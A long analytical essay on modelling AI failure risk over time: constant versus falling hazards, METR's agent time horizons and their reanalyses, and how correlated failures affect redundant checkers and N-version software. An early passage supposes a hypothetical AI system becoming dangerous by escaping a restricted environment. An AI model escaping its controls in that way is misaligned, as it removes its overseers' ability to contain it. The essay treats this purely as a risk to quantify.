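One response to these difficulties is to stop using rates. In the SketchyBot discussion, a critic proposed asking for the probability that an AI system *ever* becomes dangerous, given how long it will operate. The critic expected people to have much better intuitions about that than about the risk per second.

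The author defended the rate with three reasons. Many AI systems might become dangerous only after an unreasonably long time. People might also want to run a potentially dangerous system for a limited period. And if most of the risk lies far in the future, there is time to prepare for it. The author still gave a lot of weight to the possibility that advanced AI systems are not dangerous by default but have a roughly constant risk of becoming so at every second of operation, for example by escaping from a restricted environment or having some critical insight about the world.

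These are good reasons to care about timing, which a single lifetime figure leaves out. But how much a short run reduces the risk depends on the model. Under a constant hazard of 5% a month, running SketchyBot for one day carries a risk of about 0.17%. If its values are fixed when it is switched on and disastrous ones cause harm immediately, one day carries the full 5% risk. If a flaw acts slowly, the risk is somewhere in between, since the time limit may end the run before the flaw does its damage.

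A survival curve avoids the dispute because it shows both the timing of the risk and its total. Readers given only a single rate also need to know what changes from one period to the next. The same is true of nuclear war forecasts that convert an annual probability into a probability for a century.

### A range of per-step risks

Sometimes a forecaster can't give a single number even for one step, and will say only that the risk is between 0% and 5%.

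Probabilistic model checking, a branch of computer science, has a precise way of handling such ranges. It calculates the probability that a system behaves as required, often representing the system as a Markov chain. A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability for each move between them, where the probabilities depend only on the current state. The simplest chain for survival has two states, working and failed. At each step, a working system fails with probability p, and a failed system stays failed.

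In an uncertain Markov chain, some transition probabilities are given as ranges. If a probability p is between 0% and 5%, the chain may have one fixed but unknown value of p, or p may take any value in the range at each step. The second reading is more permissive, and the analyst finds its bounds by looking for the best and worst possible sequences of values.

After 60 steps, the probability of survival lies between 4.6% and 100% under both readings. Over unlimited time, the bounds on the probability of eventual failure are 0 and 1, so they are uninformative.

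The readings do differ in what they allow between those bounds. If p is fixed, the probability of eventual failure is 0 when p is zero and 1 otherwise. If p can change, any value in between is also possible. For example, a hazard of 5% at the first step and zero afterwards gives a 5% chance of eventual failure.

For some questions, the bounds also differ. If p is fixed and at most 5%, the probability that a system survives its first ten steps and then fails during the next ten can't exceed 24%, because a p that makes failure more likely in the second ten steps also makes it more likely in the first ten. If p can change, the probability can reach 40%, which happens when p is zero for the first ten steps and 5% for the next ten.

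Li and colleagues discuss a similar limitation in engineering. When an engineer describes uncertain parameters by ranges, the failure probability is also a range, with no information about which values inside it are more plausible. They also note that these methods have no built-in way to narrow the range with more data. A hierarchical model does, but it requires a probability distribution over the parameters.

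A single figure for survival therefore requires such a distribution, along with an assumption about how often the hazard changes. The three models below all keep p between 0% and 5%, with a mean of 2.5%:

| Belief about p | S(1) | S(60) | S(600) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, every value in the range equally likely | 97.5% | 31.4% | 3.3% | 0 |
| Fixed, either 0% or 5% with equal chances | 97.5% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 50% |
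| New independent value at each step, with either distribution | 97.5% | 21.9% | 0.000025% | 0 |

Most people who say "somewhere between 0% and 5%" have probably not decided how much weight to put on a risk of exactly zero. The limit theorem in the previous section implies that this weight alone determines the long-run survival probability when p is fixed.

Some forecasters may have no good basis for choosing a distribution. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, observes that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risks from AI and that experts often fill the gap with their best guesses at a probability, but argues that policymakers and analysts can use other tools too. A plain range is one way to avoid inventing a distribution, and it can be informative over a short period. With p between 0% and 5%, the probability of failure within five steps is at most 23%. But over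 an unlimited period, a forecaster can't give a forecast without choosing a distribution.

### Criticism of the division

Machine learning researchers have adopted the two labels widely, and several now think the labels cause confusion. Kirchhof and colleagues give an example that resembles a latent flaw. Suppose a model has narrowed the possibilities to two, that an event is certain to happen or that it is certain not to. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum for researchers who measure it by how much the remaining possibilities disagree, but close to zero for those who measure it by how many remain. A survival calculation doesn't depend on which definition is used, because it needs the probability of each possibility and the fact that the true one stays the same from step to step.

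The meaning of "irreducible" is also disputed. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error will remain however much data they collect. Kirchhof and colleagues describe one school that counts this error as aleatory, because no straight line can remove it, and another that counts it as epistemic, because a better type of model could.

Measurements haven't cleanly separated the two kinds of uncertainty either. Kirchhof and colleagues report tests of twelve methods that produce one estimate for each kind. For every method, the two estimates ranked cases in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. This is mainly evidence against the estimators, since poor estimators can give similar rankings for two things that really are different. But Kirchhof and colleagues also cite a theoretical result in which the two kinds interact even in a simple linear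 model, so the total uncertainty is not just their sum. They would keep "epistemic" and "aleatory" as rough labels but ask researchers to also state exactly what is uncertain and what task the estimate is for.

Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, think two categories are too few, because researchers use them to describe a model's uncertainty about its predictions, how more data would affect that uncertainty, the model's accuracy, and the scatter in the data. They propose starting from a decision and the losses it could lead to. They define uncertainty as the loss the decision-maker expects from the best available action, and its reducible part as the amount by which the decision-maker expects new data to lower that loss. For SketchyBot, the decision might be whether to run it for a day or for five years. The expected loss from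 each option depends on survival over that period, so the decision-maker needs the whole survival curve, and can draw it without labelling any of the uncertainty as epistemic or aleatory.

Engineers disagree about how much it matters to separate epistemic from aleatory uncertainty. Li and colleagues consider the separation crucial because blending the two can bias an analysis. The National Academies panel sees no need to label them accurately when calculating an average hazard, as long as the analyst has accounted for all of the uncertainty.

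For long-run survival, both can be right, depending on what the analyst averages. Suppose an annual hazard is fixed at either 0.1% or 1.9%, with equal probability. Compounding the average hazard of 1% over a century gives a survival probability of 36.6%. The correct figure is 52.6%, which comes from calculating survival over the full century for each hazard and then averaging the two results. The analyst can do this without calling the uncertainty epistemic.

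The labels are more useful for deciding what to investigate. The panel's advice to rely on the average hazard has an exception for cases where new information might change the estimate during a project's life. Strengthening a finished building is expensive, while learning that it is safer than expected brings only modest gains, so caution at the design stage can be worthwhile. For AI systems, too, whether a risk compounds is separate from whether research can reduce it. The risk from unknown bad inputs compounds, but developers can find and fix some of them before release. If chance settles a system's values at switch-on, the resulting risk doesn't compound, but no earlier study can reveal how those values will turn out.

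## Why hazard falls when nothing has improved

Suppose half the machines in a fleet have a hazard of 20% at every step and the other half 1%. No machine ever changes. An observer who can't tell the two kinds apart and counts failures among the machines still running will see the failure rate fall from 10.5% at the first step to about 1.3% after 20 steps.

The hazard rate falls because the high-risk machines fail first. After 20 steps, only about 1% of them are still running, compared with 82% of the low-risk ones.

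| Steps completed | High-risk share of survivors | Average hazard at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 10.6% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 40 | 0.02% | 1.0% |

The size of each drop depends on how much the hazards of the survivors differ. A machine with hazard P gets through a step with probability 1 - P, so each machine enters the next average with that weight:

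hₙ₊₁ = E[P(1 - P)] / E[1 - P] = hₙ - V/(1 - hₙ)

Here E is the average over the machines still running at step n, and V is the variance of their hazards. At the first step V is about 0.009, so the average hazard drops by one percentage point, to 9.5%. Since a variance can't be negative, the average hazard never rises when each machine's hazard is constant. It stops falling only when all the remaining machines have the same hazard.

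A machine that has survived 20 steps is much less likely to fail at its next step than a new one, but only because it is probably one of the low-risk machines. If it is a high-risk machine, it still has a 20% chance of failing at that step.

### Aircraft, prisoners and oil fields

The classic example is Proschan's *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963, reprinted 2000), which studied the times between failures of the air-conditioning systems in a fleet of jet airplanes. In the pooled data, a system's failure rate seemed to fall the longer it had run since its last failure. When Proschan looked at each airplane separately, he found the exponential pattern of a constant hazard. The hazard differed from airplane to airplane, so the short gaps between failures came disproportionately from airplanes with high hazards and the long gaps from those with low hazards. *A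 Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020) credits him with the first use of a natural mixture of exponential populations to explain a decreasing hazard.

Proschan could settle the question because he knew which airplane each failure belonged to, but that information is often missing. In *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) give the example of people released from prison, whose rate of reoffending declines with time since release. Each person might be growing less likely to reoffend, or there might be two groups, the "reformed" and the "incorrigible", each with a constant hazard. They plot a case in which 80% of the people have a hazard of 0.06 per unit of time and the rest have a hazard of 0.01. Although nobody's own risk changes, the observed hazard falls from 0.05 at the start to about 0.014 by time 75.

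Selection can also hide rising individual risk. In another of their examples, two groups start with the same low hazard and both deteriorate, one faster than the other. The observed hazard rises, drops suddenly as the frailer group dies out, and then rises again. During the drop, every individual is at greater risk than before. Oil exploration may work similarly, with discoveries in place of deaths. The biggest and most accessible fields tend to be found first, so discoveries per unit of effort can fall even as geologists get better at finding oil.

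Vaupel and Yashin warn that taking such patterns at face value can lead to bad policies when those policies depend on how individuals respond. The same problem has come up in the debate over how AI agents fail on long tasks.

### METR's time horizons and Ord's half-life

METR is a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model and a set of tools to work through a task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers give agents tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of the tasks they also pay skilled people to do the same work and record how long it takes. They then fit a curve for each agent:

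success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, H is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β controls how steeply success declines. H is the agent's 50% time horizon. The curve is called logistic because it has the standard logistic S-shape when time is on a logarithmic scale. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope on the original tasks is equivalent to multiplying the odds of failure by about 1.8 each time the task length doubles.

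Ord proposed in 2025 that a simpler rule might explain the same data: an agent has a constant hazard per minute of human time. Success then declines exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. He reasoned that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. If the subtasks are independent and equally risky per minute, their success probabilities multiply, which produces the exponential decline. How finely the task is divided doesn't matter, because an hour has the same total risk as six ten-minute pieces.

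If the hazard is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated these lengths at 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He judged that the exponential curve implied by a constant hazard fitted roughly as well as METR's overall, with one adjustable number instead of two.

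The subtask explanation also gets some support from tasks where it shouldn't apply. METR tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions about videos and found little or no relationship between its accuracy and the length of the relevant footage. METR suspects that questions about longer videos don't take more steps to answer, in which case they offer no additional chances to fail.

The constant-hazard hypothesis fitted human performance less well. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would imply 6.25% success at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the graph might combine people of different abilities. In a footnote he added that some tasks might be easier per minute than others, which would flatten an agent's curve in the same way even if its hazard were constant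 within each task. This selection effect was therefore a candidate explanation before anyone had measured a falling hazard in AI agents.

### Hamilton's reanalysis

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard generalisation of the exponential:

S(t) = exp(-(t/λ)^κ)

The scale λ is the task length at which success falls to about 37%. The shape κ determines how the hazard changes with task length t, since the hazard is proportional to t^(κ - 1). If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. The hazard rises if κ is above 1 and falls if κ is below 1. At κ = 0.6, the hazard at ten hours is about 40% of the hazard at one hour.

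Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, with the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9, and put humans at about 0.37. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but their κ was no different. He took the values below 1 as good news for long tasks, because they meant that models "get better over time" rather than accumulate errors. On this reading, humans improve faster because someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later.

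The Weibull curve fit the data no better than METR's logistic curve. By a standard criterion, each curve fit better for seven models. The logistic curve did slightly better in another comparison, which modelled all the agents together. METR reached a similar conclusion two months later in a note on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). METR repeatedly left out one family of related tasks, fitted each curve to the rest and tested its predictions on the missing family. The Weibull curve and most versions of the logistic curve did about equally well. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with the same slope for every model, which suggests that there is too little data to estimate even the slope of each model reliably.

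Hamilton's analysis changed Ord's mind about whether AI agents have a constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord wrote that they probably don't. He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

κ is below 1 for every model, but the models attempted largely the same tasks, so their results are not independent confirmations. If those tasks differ greatly in difficulty per minute, the differences can pull κ below 1 for all the models at once.

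Ord and Hamilton also summarise the estimates of κ differently. Ord describes them as clustered around 0.6, while Hamilton gives 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models. The difference greatly affects predictions at high reliability.

### Consequences for an agent with a one-hour horizon

The table shows what each curve predicts for an agent that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks. The last row uses METR's logistic curve with its average slope.

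| Curve | Success at 6 minutes | Success at 8 hours | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, κ = 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 0.4% | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 92% | 1.1% | 33 seconds |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 84% | 9% | 3 seconds |
| Weibull, κ = 0.37 (humans) | 74% | 22% | 0.04 seconds |
| Logistic, average slope | 88% | 14% | 18 seconds |

For a fixed 50% horizon, an agent with a lower κ succeeds more often on long tasks and less often on short ones. Lowering κ from 1 to 0.6 makes success on an eight-hour task about 23 times as likely, but cuts the 99% horizon (the longest task the agent completes 99% of the time) from 52 seconds to 3. The 99% horizon is 3 seconds under one of the two summaries of κ and 33 seconds under the other.

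The human row is hard to believe for very short tasks. It implies that people who succeed at half of all one-hour tasks will fail more than 1% of the time at any task longer than a twentieth of a second. The Weibull curve probably fits poorly far from the middle of the data, which is a reason not to trust it there for AI agents either.

Ord notes that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is one twentieth of the logistic curve's, and that the data don't show which curve to prefer. He slightly favours the Weibull curve as more plausible in advance, but concludes that horizons at 99% reliability are deeply uncertain. Better data would be hard to collect. In a January post on the limits of its metric, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%, because if 2% were broken,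 no agent could score above 98% and every agent's 99% horizon would be zero.

The data are also sparse for long tasks. METR (2026) announced an enlarged set of 228 tasks in the same month and counted 31 that take eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of those. METR now regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable when measured with these tasks. The evidence is therefore weakest at both ends, where the curves disagree most.

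### Whether agents get safer as they go

Each point in METR's data is the success rate on a whole task, plotted against how long that task takes a human. A lower hazard at eight hours than at one therefore means that success declines less steeply across long tasks than across short ones. It does not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, because the data don't track agents through a task. METR points out that agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent runs.

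To use the curve to describe a single run, an analyst must assume that an eight-hour task is like a one-hour task with seven more hours of similar work. This is a strong assumption. Zhao calls it the prefix assumption and notes that analysts cannot test it with METR's data, because each task appears at only one length. Hamilton cautions that difficulty and human time are basically the same thing in this dataset.

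The kind of long task also matters a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on the full set, but only about 7 hours when METR removed the publicly available tasks. Almost all of the difference came from a small group of machine-learning optimisation problems at which this model is especially good. If the longer tasks in a collection happen to suit agents, success will decline slowly with task length and κ will be low, regardless of what happens within a run.

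Selection is enough to produce the Weibull result, even if the long tasks are the same kind as the short ones. Zhao uses classical results to show that every Weibull curve with κ at or below 1 is a mixture of constant hazards. The same is true of METR's logistic curve when β is at or below 1.

The value κ = 0.5 lies between the estimates for humans and for AI models. A Weibull curve with this κ can arise even when an agent's hazard is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a one-hour horizon, and its hazard on each task is 0.24/Z² per hour of human time, where Z is drawn once per task from the standard normal distribution. Its survival averaged over all tasks then follows the κ = 0.5 curve exactly. The agent's half-life is about 1.3 hours on a typical task, more than 7.8 hours on the easiest tenth of tasks, and less than 2.7 minutes on the hardest tenth.

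METR's tasks differ greatly in difficulty for the same agent. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' guesses within a factor of four. If some tasks recorded as one hour really take 20 minutes and others take three hours, the agent's risk per recorded minute varies between them even if its risk per true minute is the same. This variation flattens the curve and lowers the fitted κ.

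The curve is consistent even with agents that get worse as they go. Zhao considers tasks whose hazards differ by a fixed multiplier, with the same mix of multipliers at every task length. A Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 could then come from runs whose own shape is any value from 0.6 upwards. At a shape of 2, the hazard doubles between one hour and two hours into a run. The fitted κ is only a lower limit on the shape within a run, so a value below 1 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard.

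The choice of curve may also matter. A logistic curve with β above 1 has a hazard that rises and then falls, which no mixture of constant hazards can produce. Zhao's estimate of β exceeded 1 for 15 of 32 models on METR's first data release, but for only one of 20 on the second. Hamilton's κ estimates all indicate a falling hazard, and Zhao's slopes make that conclusion look less secure, but they are weak evidence of a rising hazard because Zhao gives no margins of error for them.

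The comparison with humans is also uneven because an AI model's curve covers one model on many tasks, while the human curve covers many people and so reflects differences in ability as well as in task difficulty. METR adds that people often failed for reasons irrelevant to the measurement. The human κ of 0.37 may therefore reflect a more varied group rather than a better ability to recover from mistakes.

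Whether the hazard falls because of selection or improvement doesn't affect predictions for a new task drawn at random from the same collection. If the curve implies 9% success at eight hours, that prediction holds in either case. The cause does matter for decisions about a run in progress. If agents become safer as they work, an operator could watch the first hour closely and relax afterwards. If the hazard is constant on each task, a first hour without failure is evidence that the task is easy for the agent, but it would be no reason to relax on a task already known to be hard. Hamilton's suggestion that developers should train models to reduce their hazard over time, as he believes people do, also depends on the curve describing what happens within a run.

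Even if the hazard falls during a run, a Weibull curve leaves no immune fraction of runs that would never fail. Its total hazard, (t/λ)^κ, grows without limit for any positive κ, so the probability of success goes to zero. With a one-hour horizon, that probability drops below 1% after about 7 hours for κ = 1, 24 hours for κ = 0.6 and 167 hours for κ = 0.37. But the decline to zero is an assumption built into the formula. METR's logistic curve also goes to zero, so an analyst who fits either curve could not find a plateau even if the data contained one.

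### Data that would separate the explanations

One approach is to record when things go wrong during a run. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for agents that can end an episode at any of 20 steps by making a claim. It treats the first claim as the event, plots Kaplan-Meier curves and estimates a separate hazard for each step. Because these data follow actual runs, the estimates don't depend on the prefix assumption, but they are still affected by selection. If some agents or situations are riskier than others in ways the model leaves out, the risky runs will end early and the hazard will still appear to fall.

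A more direct test would give agents the same task at several lengths. Zhao proposes nested versions, in which the short task is the opening part of the long one, with repeated runs of each. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of task A and a 30% chance on task B. Averaged across the two tasks, it fails in the first hour 40% of the time. It completes two hours 81% of the time on A and 9% on B, or 45% on average, so 25% of the runs that survive the first hour fail in the second. The pooled hazard falls from 40% to 25%, while the hazard stays at 10% on A and 70% on B. Separate results for each task would show this. If the agent were improving, the hazard would be lower in the second hour on both tasks.

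The second hour might contain easier work, so the order of the parts should vary where the task allows it. Zhao also suggests planting errors during a run, to measure separately how well agents recover from mistakes and how far one mistake leads to more. The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues combined planted errors with turns that all required the same kind of work. They found that hazard rose, the opposite of what a literal reading of κ would predict, although their task was far simpler than METR's.

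## When correlation helps and when it harms

Correlation between failures helps a system that needs every step to succeed and harms one that relies on a backup. The covariance measures both effects.

Suppose each of two steps fails with probability p. The covariance c is the amount by which the chance of a double failure exceeds its value under independence:

P(both fail) = p² + c

To get the chance of at least one failure, add the two risks and subtract the double failures, which the sum counts twice. The result is 2p - p² - c, so

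P(no failure) = 1 - 2p + p² + c = (1 - p)² + c

If two possible failures each have probability p, positive covariance between them raises the chance that neither occurs by exactly as much as it raises the chance that both do. The average number of failures per run stays at 2p, but the failures fall in fewer runs, so more runs have none.

In a mixture model, the same is true for any number of steps, by the convexity argument given earlier (a case of Jensen's inequality). The steps don't have to be equally risky. Suppose a machine does one delicate job and one easy one, and hot weather raises the risk of both. Averaged over the weather, the chance of getting through both jobs is at least the product of the two average survival probabilities. If hot weather made one job riskier and the other safer, the covariance would be negative and the chance of getting through both would fall below that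 product.

Outside mixture models, a positive correlation between every pair of steps doesn't guarantee higher survival. Suppose three steps all fail together 26% of the time, exactly one fails 72% of the time (each equally often), and none fails the remaining 2%. Each step then fails half the time. Any two fail together 26% of the time, against 25% under independence, so every pair has a correlation of 0.04. But the chance of surviving all three steps is 2%, far below the 12.5% that geometric compounding gives.

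### A paper that claims the reverse

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that AI agents' errors are positively correlated across steps and that this makes success decline faster than geometrically. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, which they sorted by human completion time into short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30), long (30 to 120) and very long. Their appendix gives a theoretical basis for the claim. For T steps with error rate ε and covariance ρε² between any two steps, it states that

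P(no failure) ≤ exp(-εT - ρε²T(T - 1)/2)

This inequality is false even for two steps. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the covariance is 0.01, so the true probability is 0.9² + 0.01 = 0.82, which exceeds the inequality's upper limit of 0.811. The gap is much larger for the built-in defect that breaks 1% of systems on their first job and would break them on every later one. Over 1,000 jobs, the inequality's upper limit is less than 1 in 10^2,000, while the true chance of survival is 99%.

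The derivation starts from the correct fact that positive correlation increases the variance of the number of failures. But a larger variance around the same average makes unusually low counts, including zero, more likely as well as unusually high ones. In the two-step example, the chances of zero, one and two failures are 81%, 18% and 1% under independence, and 82%, 16% and 2% with the correlation.

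The main text also claims that the chance of failure grows at least in proportion to ε × exp(ρT) when errors are correlated. That expression has no upper limit as T increases, so it can't describe a probability.

The measurements don't show a general faster-than-geometric decline either. Khanal and colleagues treat long tasks as about four times the length of short ones, so the geometric prediction is the success rate on short tasks raised to the fourth power. They work this out for one model, Qwen3 30B, which did worse than predicted. Here is the same calculation for all ten:

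| Model | Short tasks | Geometric prediction for long tasks | Observed on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
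| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Eight of the ten models did better than the geometric prediction. On medium tasks, which the paper treats as twice the length of short ones, only four did. On very long tasks, six models scored higher than on long ones, and the average rose from 50.5% to 52.1%, which could not happen if the risk per step were fixed.

The table does not prove that correlation helps, though. Khanal and colleagues report 95% margins of error, and with these applied to both the short and the long figures, only Mistral 24B clearly departs from the prediction. Differences in difficulty between tasks also keep the pooled success rate up, as they may in METR's data. The fourfold ratio refers to human time, and an agent may need only 4 to 8 actions for a long document-processing task, compared with 3 to 5 for the paper's example of a short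 one. A smaller ratio would raise the geometric predictions, and fewer models would beat them.

Longer tasks may contain harder steps, which would explain the two exceptions more simply than correlation does. A typical short programming task is fixing one faulty line, while a typical long one is adding login security to several parts of an application. If Qwen3 30B's risk of failure over each stretch the length of a short task were 31% on long tasks instead of 24%, independent steps would produce its 22.2%.

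Khanal and colleagues' other evidence also fits this explanation. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it completed any subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. Khanal and colleagues call this a direct fingerprint of correlated errors. But they divided every task into three to six subtasks regardless of its length, so the first subtask of a two-hour task is probably much more work than the first subtask of a short one. Runs also stopped when they reached a limit on steps or on the amount of text processed, and long tasks are more likely to reach it.

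### Errors that persist

Khanal and colleagues plausibly suggest that an agent tends to stick with a mistake once it has made one. As with the errors that Sinha and colleagues planted, this dependence acts only after the first mistake, so it can't reduce the chance of a flawless run. An agent that errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 90% afterward has a 36.6% chance of 100 flawless steps, the same as an agent that errs independently on 1% of all steps.

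The later errors raise the average error rate to about 34% over the 100 steps. If each step carried that risk independently, about two runs in 10^18 would be flawless. Even here, survival is far higher than that.

Persisting in mistakes lowers an agent's success on tasks where it can repair them. Suppose an agent errs on 5% of steps and repairs 80% of its errors, so the hazard, the chance that a step leaves a permanent failure, is 1%. If the agent sticks with its mistakes and repairs only 40%, the hazard rises to 3%, and its chance of getting through 100 steps drops from 36.6% to 4.8%. Khanal and colleagues may have observed this effect. But the drop comes from the higher hazard and would be the same if the steps were independent.

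### A thousand copies and two checkers

Correlation does harm when many failures at once are much worse than a few. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a program, each with a 1% chance of failing this year. The expected number of failures is ten, whatever the correlation. If the copies fail independently, at least one failure is almost certain, and the chance of between 4 and 16 failures is about 96%. If they all share one possible flaw, there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

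| Number of failures that causes a disaster | Independent copies | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 99.996% | 1% |
| 10 or more | 54% | 1% |
| 20 or more | 0.3% | 1% |
| 100 or more | less than 1 in 10^60 | 1% |

If a single failure would be a catastrophe, a shared flaw is much safer than independent failures. If the company can repair ten broken copies but not a hundred, independence is safer. With these numbers, the advantage switches at 19 failures. If every failure does the same damage, the expected loss is equal in both cases, although only the shared flaw can cause many times the expected annual damage. Copies of one AI model are probably somewhere between fully independent and fully correlated, since they share their weights but receive different work.

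Correlation does the most harm to backups. Suppose two checkers each miss 1% of errors, and an error causes damage only if both miss it. If the checkers are independent, 0.01% of errors get through. If they miss exactly the same errors, 1% get through, and the second checker adds nothing. Even with a correlation of 0.1 between their misses, about 0.11% get through, eleven times as many as if the checkers were independent.

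In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report that the software protection system for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor had to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Two systems that each fail on 1 in 100 demands would together meet that requirement if their failures were independent, but could fail up to 100 times as often as allowed if their failures were correlated.

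### Why separately written programs fail together

N-version programming is one way to seek independence. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, and a voter takes the majority output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate development doesn't make the programs fail independently.

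They imagine a large population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of that population whose program would get x wrong. Two teams picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², because their work is independent once the input is known. But the voter sends both programs the same input, and some inputs are harder than others. Averaging over the inputs gives

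P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance takes the place of the covariance c. It is zero only if every input that occurs is equally difficult. This is a mixture model in which the hidden quantity is the input's difficulty, and the programs' failures are correlated even though the programmers copied nothing from each other.

A small spread in difficulty across inputs can undo most of the benefit of using several programs. Suppose every program gets the same 99% of inputs right, and half of all programs get the other 1% wrong. A single program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. Two programs both fail on 0.25%, a hundred times the 0.0025% expected if their failures were independent. A majority vote among three fails on 0.5%, the same as a single program. If 80% of programs got the hard inputs wrong, the vote would fail on 0.90% of inputs and a single program on 0.80%.

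Adding more programs doesn't solve this. With enough programs, the majority is almost certain to be right on every input that fewer than half the population gets wrong, and almost certain to be wrong on every input that more than half gets wrong. The failure rate therefore levels off at the share of inputs that more than half the population gets wrong, plus half the share that exactly half gets wrong, much as survival levels off at the immune fraction.

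Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one correlation coefficient could capture all this, since the chance of a shared wrong answer probably varies from input to input. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* treats their result as the first major breakthrough in modelling software diversity, and makes the variance of that chance across inputs the key quantity.

Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods and found that this lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, so the covariance between the two patterns replaces the variance, and covariance can be negative. If one method fails 2% of the time on half of the inputs and never on the rest, and the other method does the reverse, each fails 1% of the time overall but they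 never fail together.

The same fault can cause failures that are independent over time but simultaneous across copies. Littlewood and colleagues describe software faults much like the adversarial questions discussed earlier: the inputs that trigger failure are fixed, but they arrive unpredictably. One program's failures can therefore be independent over time. Two identical copies also fail independently when they receive separate inputs, but when they receive the same input, either both fail or neither does.

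### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the independence assumption directly. They asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program in Pascal without discussing it with each other. The program reads radar data and uses 15 conditions, mostly geometric, to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Each student received 15 worked examples, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set of tests so that the testing wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them.

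Knight and Leveson ran the 27 accepted programs on one million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs per input with those of a carefully tested reference program. Six programs never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed 9,656 times. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that two or more programs would fail on about 127 inputs if failures were independent. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher, and eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

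The students had made some of the same mistakes. To check whether three points lie on a line, a program can measure the angle between them, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. One program failed 231 times because of this, and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. But a shared mistake doesn't always make programs fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results when rounding matters. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times as a result, but the mistake made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

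About half of the faults involved two or more programs, including programs from different universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, or that testing removes unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. They note that the result concerns one small program and shows that assuming independence overstates the reliability of N-version systems, not that such systems are useless. Some advocates of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson accuse them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

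Testing can't establish that extremely reliable programs fail independently, although it can reveal dependence between moderately reliable ones, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two programs each fail on one input in 100,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail together on about one input in ten billion, so even a billion tests would probably produce no joint failures.

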